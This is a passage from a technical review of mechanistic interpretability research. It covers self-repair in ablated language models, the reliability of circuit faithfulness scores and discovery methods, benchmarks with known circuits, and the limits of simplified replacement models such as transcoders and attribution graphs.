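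Self-repair also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared the drop in the answer's score after ablation with the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises that score. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose the ablated layer's output.

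After ablations in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from attention. On one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed more when the researchers ablated layer 18. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score. They lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it, much as the negative heads do in GPT-2. The MLP layers' share of the recovery grew with depth.

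*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M one at a time and found both kinds of response. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression weakened. Almost no suppression remained after ten removals.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so something else must be able to cause it.

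### Self-repair in ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked at single heads on ordinary text rather than a chosen task. They studied models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families with up to 7 billion parameters. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, and ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation correctly measures how much worse the model does without the head, but 0.2 is less than half of what the head contributes when it is present.

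Self-repair appeared in many of the later layers of every model tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from one token to the next. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, so the model did better after losing a head that had been helping. No single correction factor can therefore convert the result of an ablation into a head's true contribution.

Some self-repair comes from the final layer normalization. Removing a helpful head's output usually makes the residual stream slightly smaller, so dividing by its size leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head would lower the score to 9.5, but scaling up the remaining vector by 2% brings it to 9.69. The scaling recovers more than a third of the loss, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that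 normalization accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they stress that this figure is rough.

More of it comes from small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

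The normalization result makes it less likely that models have learned to repair themselves. Ablation puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, and some of the apparent repair may be a side effect. Rushing and Nanda also speculate that the residual stream may serve as a draft of the answer, with each layer correcting the errors that remain. A later head that can copy names would then do so whenever no earlier head has.

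They don't think self-repair makes circuit diagrams useless, because researchers only have to decide which heads matter, and a few usually matter far more than the rest. Those heads would stand out even if ablation considerably understated their effects. This argument works well for the name movers. It is weaker for heads near the cutoff and doesn't apply to the backups, which do little until other heads fail. Whether the backups belong in the diagram depends on its purpose. They are a small part of how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence, but anyone who wanted to stop it from doing so by removing heads would need to know about them.

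### Larger circuits for higher standards

Recovering the last few percent of the margin can require most of the network, even when a circuit already keeps 87% of it. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how many connections a circuit for the same task needs to reach different levels of faithfulness. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections, which run between heads and MLP layers. Elimadi used an automatic method, EAP-IG, to estimate each connection's importance from gradients. The circuit kept the most important connections, and the rest carried their values from a prompt with the two names swapped.

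Elimadi trained GPT-2 small on another billion tokens of web text to make it comparable to a second copy, which had been trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its token vectors (adversarial training). Both copies chose the right name more than 99% of the time.

| Faithfulness | Connections, standard training | Share of all connections | Connections, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
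| 70% | 512 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49% | 2,000 |

For the standard model, going from 85% to 95% increased the circuit from 3% of the connections to about half. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, each roughly double the one before, so the number of connections needed for 95% could be between 8,000 and 16,000. A standard model trained on a different set of web pages needed 4,000 connections for 90% and 8,000 for 95%. The method ranks connections by estimated importance and doesn't search for the smallest set that works, so a better method might also find smaller circuits.

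These percentages are not comparable with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, because faithfulness scores are sensitive to how the test is done. Wang and colleagues kept whole heads, left the MLP layers alone and used average values for everything else. But the pattern fits what the causal scrubbing test suggested, that there are a few important paths and many minor ones.

The task does not require this long tail, since the adversarially trained model needed at most an eighth as many tested connections for 95% faithfulness. The other adversarially trained models in the study had similar results. So a compact diagram can describe one network fairly completely and another poorly, even if the two give almost the same answers. A researcher who stopped at 85% faithfulness would have missed this difference, because the two circuits were the same size at that level.

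### Fifteen templates

Wang and colleagues generated all their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After [John] and [Mary] went to the [place], [John] gave a [object] to". They filled the templates with 100 English first names, each a single token, and a short list of places and objects. They used each template with the two names in either order.

To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template, which removed only what varies between those sentences. Every sentence calls for a name at the end, for instance, so ablating a head doesn't remove its contribution to predicting a name. Components that do the same thing in every prompt therefore look unimportant and are left out of the circuit.

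After the paper appeared, a researcher at Redwood and one at Anthropic discussed online whether this kind of study has any advantage over studying a trained toy model. The Redwood researcher, who had skimmed at least 10,000 passages of the kind of web text GPT-2 learned from, thought that sentences in exactly this form were not central to that text, so training put little pressure on GPT-2 to be good at this precise task. It therefore wasn't clear to the researcher that the circuit was much more interesting than one from a small network trained only on such prompts.

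The Anthropic researcher said that the toy model might be preferable. Real language models seem to store many features and circuits in superposition, so components that look simple on a narrow set of prompts may do something else on other text. In early work on arithmetic, the researcher had found neat patterns by looking only at sums, but the explanation failed on the full range of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things. A toy model is trained only on the narrow prompts, so an explanation that covers them covers everything it learned. We don't know how much the toy has in common with a large model, but that limitation is at least obvious.

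One reason to study real models on narrow inputs, according to the Redwood researcher, is that people will want to know why a model behaved strangely in a particular situation. Another is that toy models may miss parts of a circuit. A network trained only to complete these sentences would have had little use for the negative heads, which lower the right answer's score. These heads make sense only as part of what GPT-2 does with other text, so a toy model would probably not have revealed them. The same may be true of the backup heads. The benchmark InterpBench includes a simplified version of this circuit, which makes its mechanism easier to check but can't show what else a trained model would add.

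### What happens when the prompts change

Under the three-step rule, no name remains if both occur twice, so the model should do worse on such prompts. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The circuit correctly predicted this result, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of the prompts without it.

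But the model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of these prompts, which the rule doesn't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the original circuit on prompts in which the right name appears two or three times. The circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Its margin was 1.285 times the model's with two mentions and 2.586 times with three. A circuit meant to summarize how the model works should also reproduce the model's errors, so a ratio far above 1 counts against it.

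They traced the excess to how researchers isolate the circuit. Wang and colleagues had defined it as heads at particular positions, with the duplicate-token heads active only at the second "John". Ablating everything else also removes the signal that "Mary" is a repeat, so the circuit solves an easier problem than the model does.

Nainani and colleagues also looked for circuits on the new prompts and found ones that reused all 26 heads and added only 10 or 20 connections. This supports the original study more than the Anthropic researcher's experience with arithmetic would have suggested, though the new prompts were still short sentences about two people and a gift. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) also describes a different discovery method, which traces whole paths from input to output and recovered the same circuit on this task.

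The connections between the heads are less stable. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly. The circuits fell into groups by prompt format. In GPT-2 small, the grouping depended strongly on the order of the two people's roles, such as whether the sentence begins with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". In Pythia, it depended more on the wording. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both orders and all 15 templates, so their diagram combines circuits that GPT-2 uses on different sentences and may not match the circuit for any particular sentence.

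## Can tests and benchmarks tell an accurate simple account from an inaccurate one?

The name-completion circuit kept 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name in one test and 22% in a stricter one. These numbers can't show which test is better, because nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 completes names. To check a test, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know.

### Networks with a known circuit

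Compiled transformers are the obvious choice for such tests. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 programs and the transformers that Tracr compiles from them. They recommend using the collection to test methods but not to develop them, because a method that can explain such sparse, simple weights may fail to explain trained ones.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine known circuits with realistic weights. They used gradient descent to train 86 small transformers, each to implement a circuit chosen in advance. Eighty-five of the circuits came from Tracr programs, and the other was a simplified version of the name-completion circuit.

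The training uses interchange interventions, which are a form of resampling ablation. The researchers assign each variable in the program to a component of the network. They run the network on one input but replace a component's output with the output it would have on another input, then make the same swap in the program. Training penalizes the network if its result differs from the program's, which pushes each component to carry the variable assigned to it.

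This penalty alone is not enough. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and stores 3x in a variable assigned to component A. The network adds the outputs of three components, and training arrives at A = 3x, B = x + 2 and C = −x. The sum is right for every x. If x is 1 and A's output is replaced with its output for x = 4, the network gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, and so does the program when its variable is changed in the same way. But B and C also contain terms in x that cancel each other and aren't in the program. If only B's output is replaced with its output for x = 4, the network gives 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 instead of 5.

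Strict interchange intervention training adds a step that swaps the outputs of components with no counterpart in the program and penalizes any change in the result. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, components outside the circuit often affected the output in models trained without this penalty, but had little effect in models trained with it.

There are two kinds of evidence that the strictly trained networks are realistic. For the task of counting x's, the weights in one MLP matrix had much the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained network, whereas most of the compiled weights were zero. And on 11 tasks, when researchers ablated whatever a circuit-discovery method rejected at a range of thresholds, the strictly trained networks' accuracy followed that of ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did. Neither result shows that ordinary training would produce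 the same mechanism. The bracket-matching models, for example, had ordinary weights and mostly did not use the attention pattern people expected.

### Which discovery method is best?

A discovery method searches a network for the circuit behind a behavior. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Another, subnetwork probing, uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Earlier tests, on compiled circuits and circuits that people had found by hand, did not show a significant difference between the two. On 16 InterpBench models, ACDC was better than subnetwork probing at ranking true connections above the others. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Elimadi used, did about as well as ACDC. EAP,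 a simpler version that doesn't average the gradients over several steps, did poorly.

The way the researchers made the models may have affected this ranking. The models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every interchange test. Subnetwork probing and EAP rely on gradients, while ACDC doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because EAP-IG also uses gradients and still did well.

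Other comparisons rank the methods differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that copy a repeated sequence in Pythia models. In the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. They point out that EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so the ones it selects may not join up into a working circuit. But in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on name completion in GPT-2, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model on 98.1% of test prompts and ACDC's on 94.7%. A good result on InterpBench therefore doesn't reliably predict which method will do best on a given language model.

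InterpBench's models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them because the models have too few features. They consider the benchmark a minimum standard, since a method that fails on it should not be expected to work on large models. But the small gradients could make a method fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere.

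Components outside the circuits do affect the output under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strict penalty allows such effects. In the example, B could always output 2. Swapping B's output between inputs would then change nothing, but replacing it with zero would lower every answer by 2.

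A known circuit can also be hard to write down as a list of connections. Geng and colleagues found that one InterpBench circuit was listed with 30 connections, but they needed 587 to reproduce what its components did when the benchmark's own software ran them. Researchers have to judge circuits from ordinary trained transformers by scores because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out, there is no established way to obtain one that is unique or provably correct.

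### What a faithfulness score measures

The usual score for circuit faithfulness has the same form as loss recovered, but it can use any measure of performance, such as the margin between two names. A perfect circuit scores 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also computes the score with only the circuit ablated. This second score should be 0, because the rest of the model should do no better than a model with everything ablated.

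These two tests can disagree. A circuit may be able to do the task by itself even though the model hardly needs it, because other components compensate when it is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a score called "kill", which is 1 if removing the circuit hurts performance as much as ablating everything under study. A high faithfulness score with a low kill score suggests that the model has another way to do the task.

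The faithfulness score can also be misleading for a single prompt. Suppose ablating everything would change the model's performance by only 0.01, and the circuit overshoots the model's performance by 0.2. The score is then 0.21 ÷ 0.01, or 21. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a prompt on which the score of a circuit with 31 connections was 0.267 away from perfect, while that of a larger circuit was about 80 away. Across prompts, the worst scores usually occurred where the denominator was close to zero. The gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless. Still, an average over prompts can depend heavily on a few where the model barely shows the behavior.

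A circuit's test result depends heavily on which connections the test keeps. Many studies select components and then keep all their outgoing connections, including ones the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. Keeping all of them raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a diagram can seem to work because of connections it doesn't show.

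### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score may still be useful for choosing between circuits, even if its exact value is hard to interpret. Geng and colleagues tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. Their main faithfulness score compares the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to each possible next token t:

faithfulness = −average of Σ p(t) log(p(t) ÷ q(t))

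Here p(t) is the full model's probability and q(t) is the probability when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The sum, called the KL divergence, grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The best possible score is 0, which means they are identical.

They then measured on new prompts how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes. If the score preferred the circuit that agreed less often, they counted the pair as misranked. (For one task, Greater-Than, they counted correct answers instead of agreement. The model has to complete a phrase like "from 1732 to 17" with a later year.)

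They ran four discovery methods on four tasks that earlier researchers had studied in models trained on text. With resampling ablation, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs from the same method. The table also shows, in brackets, how many percentage points of agreement one would lose on average by following the score in the misranked pairs:

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
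|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that are not ties. With resampling, the score does much better, and most of its mistakes are between circuits that are almost equally good. Some of these mistakes may be due to chance, because each measurement used only 100 prompts. With zero ablation, the score is not much better than choosing at random.

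The errors don't depend on the discovery methods. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by replacing some parts of a known or published circuit with parts outside it. Among such circuits for Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other.

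Some misranking is bound to occur, because a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still give a different answer. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, so it produces the wrong name. Another produces the right name but gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The KL divergence is 0.007 for the first and 0.69 for the second, so the circuit with the wrong answer scores much better, though this isn't obviously a mistake.

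Geng and colleagues attribute at least part of the misranking to ablation itself. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's parts normally receive from the rest of the model, so a circuit may score highly because it works well with the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least half a percentage point, where the error also occurred on new prompts. For each pair, they tried restoring the normal values of up to 50 random sets of connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one set reversed the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

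This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

Geng and colleagues' standard for judging circuits has a similar problem. They measured the circuits' answers while the rest of the model was under resampling ablation, so the "better" circuit is the one that does better under resampling. We would therefore expect scores based on zero ablation to conflict with this standard more often than scores based on resampling. If they had measured the answers under zero ablation, the resampling score might have looked like the unreliable one. Some evidence supports their standard, since the known circuits in InterpBench agreed with their models on more than 97% of answers, and agreement generally fell as they swapped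 more parts. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model only 34% of the time. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement can't establish that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

With resampling and the four methods pooled, the score misranked 18.0% of pairs from the models trained on text and 8.7% from the InterpBench models. The tasks and models differ in many ways, but this fits the concern that a method or score may do better on a benchmark than on the models people want to understand. Using several scores gives only limited protection against misranking. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the models trained on text, three different scores all ranked the worse circuit higher, although the difference was at least five percentage points in only 144 of these.

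### Circuits that change with the data

Discovery methods can also return different circuits for the same model and task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compare a single discovered circuit to a statistical estimate without an error bar. When they measured the exact effect of ablating each connection in GPT-2 small, it varied widely between prompts for the same task. Estimating the effects from gradients adds further error. Small differences in score can then determine whether a connection is included. With a cutoff of 0.05, a connection that scores 0.051 on one set of prompts and 0.049 on another is in the first circuit but not the second. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on many resampled sets of prompts and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

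Better estimates reduce some of this variation. Wu and colleagues developed a version of EAP-IG that accounts for how unevenly a connection's activity changes as one input gradually turns into another. When they drew new prompts from the same templates, its circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

Rewording the prompts is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs in many kinds of sentence, looking for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Models that OpenAI researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights also used different circuits for different templates.

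However, circuits with different connections don't necessarily use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked Pythia models to continue sequences like "A B C D … A B C" with "D", and varied only how common the words were. They got 75 circuits, from three runs for each combination of five models and five word lists. The average overlap between circuits for different word lists (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits for rare words were also larger in most of the models, so it looked as if the models had special mechanisms for them.

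Further tests did not support this. The researchers took the connections that ACDC had selected for only one word list and added them to the core that all the circuits shared. The added connections improved performance on the other word lists 81–97% as much as on the list they came from. Only 1–2% of these connections appeared in all three runs on the same list. In the four larger models, the connections common to most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. ACDC seems to have been selecting among several connections that would work equally well.

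The same tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two tasks. In these models, the circuits for the two tasks differed both in their connections and in what they could do.

These results are a reason for caution about the study by Wu and colleagues, which relied mainly on overlap. Before concluding that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for different templates, one would want to run each template's circuit on the others. In one case that does support their view, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to try to push the model toward plural verbs on another, and the model moved toward singular verbs instead.

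### Many accounts that pass the same tests

A network can have several incompatible explanations even when researchers can check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in more than one way, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

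The researchers first listed every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron that fit its activations, and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit. They also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its variables, testing the matches with interchange interventions. Both algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 such matches.

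As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so a language model, which does many tasks, might allow fewer accounts than these results suggest. But a network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. A task with more varied inputs would give an incorrect account more chances to fail.

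Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for one set of connections that could complete names, then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and only 96 in common, an overlap of 4.1%. With either set kept and every other connection set to zero, the model chose the right name over the wrong one every time.

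Chen and colleagues conclude that having many valid mechanisms for the task is part of how the model normally works, whereas backup heads become important only after damage. They criticize benchmarks that score a method by how closely its circuit matches a single correct one. This criticism applies more to the assumption that ordinary models have one correct circuit than to InterpBench's own models, where strict training keeps components outside the chosen circuit from affecting the answer.

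But the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses both sets. The search could choose from about 32,000 connections, and it may have assembled a set that can do the task but doesn't do it in the full model. Wen and colleagues proved that even a large random transformer contains good approximations of smaller ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set from GPT-2, the model chose the right name 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections were still there. Evidently the second set can't take over when the first is missing, even though it works alone.

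Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control the model, several explanations may be equally useful, as long as they agree on the inputs people care about, including any that are out of distribution. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions.

### Stricter tests and comparing mechanisms

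One way to rule out more accounts is to test every step of an explanation as well as its final answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, require a program with one step for each stage of the network, and rules for translating activations into the program's symbols and back. They then make four checks:

- Each step gives the right result when it receives its input from the network.
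- The steps also give the right results when they run one after another.
- Replacing one stage of the network with its step rarely changes the final answer.
- Replacing all the stages up to some point rarely changes the answer either.

The second and fourth checks catch errors that build up, as errors did when Redwood tested the parts of the induction-head diagram together. Palumbo and colleagues note that the evidence for the modular-addition circuit came from tests of individual steps, not of how errors build up across them.

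Palumbo and colleagues applied the checks to a two-layer transformer that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether a list of ten conditions, such as "x or y" and "y or not z", can all be true at once. They concluded that the first layer reads the conditions and the second tries out possible combinations of true and false, of which there are at most 32 because the lists use at most five variables. The checks require a complete program for the network, which nobody has for a language model, and the researchers say the checks may not be sufficient in every case.

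*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a score, called congruity, for deciding whether two networks share a mechanism without first describing it. The method makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. It then measures how close networks are by how well a linear formula can convert one's activations into the other's. If the two original networks share a mechanism, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second, and congruity is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other's, congruity is 0.

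Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count. They used strict interchange training to make 100 networks for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can therefore be used to detect related algorithms as well as identical ones.

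They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on name completion, where earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers aren't sure why. If the method is reliable, someone could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one with the same mechanism. But the method needs a circuit for each network to make the variants. If that circuit leaves out something important, the variants may no longer share the original's mechanism, and the comparison could be wrong.

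## What goes wrong when a simplified copy stands in for the trained model?

A simplified copy of a trained network can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still behave differently on new ones.

### A bracket matcher cut to four dimensions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured this on two-layer transformers that match brackets. They trained the models on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The trained models resembled the hand-built algorithm of Yao and colleagues, in which the second layer attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

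To simplify this second attention layer, the researchers recorded its queries and keys on 1,000 training strings, found the directions along which these vectors varied most, and discarded everything outside the top few. With only four directions left, the copy's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the copy would have underestimated how well the model generalizes.

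Another simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers replaced the layer's attention with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. This copy also matched the original on unfamiliar patterns, but it did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% of closing brackets right.

The errors go both ways because the two simplifications remove different things. The strongest directions in the queries and keys encode coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. When the model attends to the wrong bracket, that bracket is often two levels too high or too low, so its depth is still correctly odd or even. Finer differences between depths vary less on the training strings, so they are among the first to be removed, but the model needs them on new strings. Even a copy with eight directions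 did badly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original matched correctly.

A simplified copy with one-hot attention makes the trained model look more reliable than it is, because the copy follows the textbook algorithm more strictly. On deeply nested strings, the trained model sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but also attends too much to others. Suppose the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and two brackets of another type get 30% each. The resulting mixture favors the wrong type by 60 to 40, whereas the one-hot copy attends only to the right bracket.

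Fitting the simplification to more varied strings might close some of the gap. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be important for generalizing while accounting for little of the variation, so a method that keeps the largest variation could still lose it.

They also trained four-layer models on Java to predict the next character of code, then made simplified copies by reducing the queries and keys of one head at a time from 64 dimensions to as few as 16. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the copies matched its predictions more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. There was no such gap for Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

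The gap between languages was small for spaces and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names that appeared earlier in the code. For these repeated names, simplifying a single head, which seemed to be an induction head, reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one part at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger differences.

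### Transcoders and attribution graphs

For large language models, the usual simplified copy replaces the MLP layers with transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that a transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. This makes it much easier to calculate how one feature affects a later one, because researchers don't have to trace the effect through the original neurons.

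*Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs based on cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. Putting the transcoder in place of every MLP layer, and leaving the attention layers alone, gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so researchers who want to explain the original's answer to one prompt construct a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, fix the attention patterns and the normalization factors at the values from that run, and add an error term to each transcoder's output:

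error term = MLP output − transcoder output

Suppose an MLP layer writes 5 into one slot and the transcoder writes 4. The error term is 1, and adding it gives the correct value of 5. If the MLP layer writes 2 on another prompt and the transcoder writes 3, adding the same error term gives 4 instead of 2. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the local model behaves identically to the original only on the prompt for which researchers built it. Even on that prompt, the match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always wrote 0 would also give an exact local model, because the error terms would supply the MLP layers' entire output.

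The attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. Each arrow's weight is the activation of the feature it starts from times the strength of the connection, and the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. An error term stands for whatever the MLP layer computed that the transcoder missed. No arrows lead into it, so the graph can't show where that part came from. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

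Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why a head attended where it did. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt", which is the step that the induction-head diagram explains. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used the same construction on image generators, where each graph explains one feature at one step of generation rather than a whole picture.

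### How closely replacement models match the original

How often a replacement model agrees with the original depends heavily on the prompts. For an 18-layer Anthropic model, the replacement model with the largest cross-layer transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B, but the prompts followed a few fixed templates for managing a chatbot's memory, some of which called for one of only four commands, such as ADD or DELETE.

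Researchers also measure how much of the variation in the MLP outputs a transcoder fails to reproduce. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 27% for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over its 36 layers, with 360 active features per token. The middle layers were the hardest to reproduce. When every layer had the same number of active features, layers 15 to 19 each left more than 40% unexplained. Varying the number of active features by layer reduced this by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, but made results slightly worse in the last nine layers.

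Two scores describe how much of a computation an attribution graph captures. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features rather than error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the tokens. Suppose a graph is a chain of five steps, and each node gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error term. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

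For one sample prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reports a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the models and prompts differ.

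The choice of score can hide a serious mismatch between the copy and the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports an experiment that edited one fact in a language model but kept the transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. Neither score moved much on prompts about related facts. The error terms did reveal that the copy no longer fit the model, but someone who looked only at completeness might have missed it.

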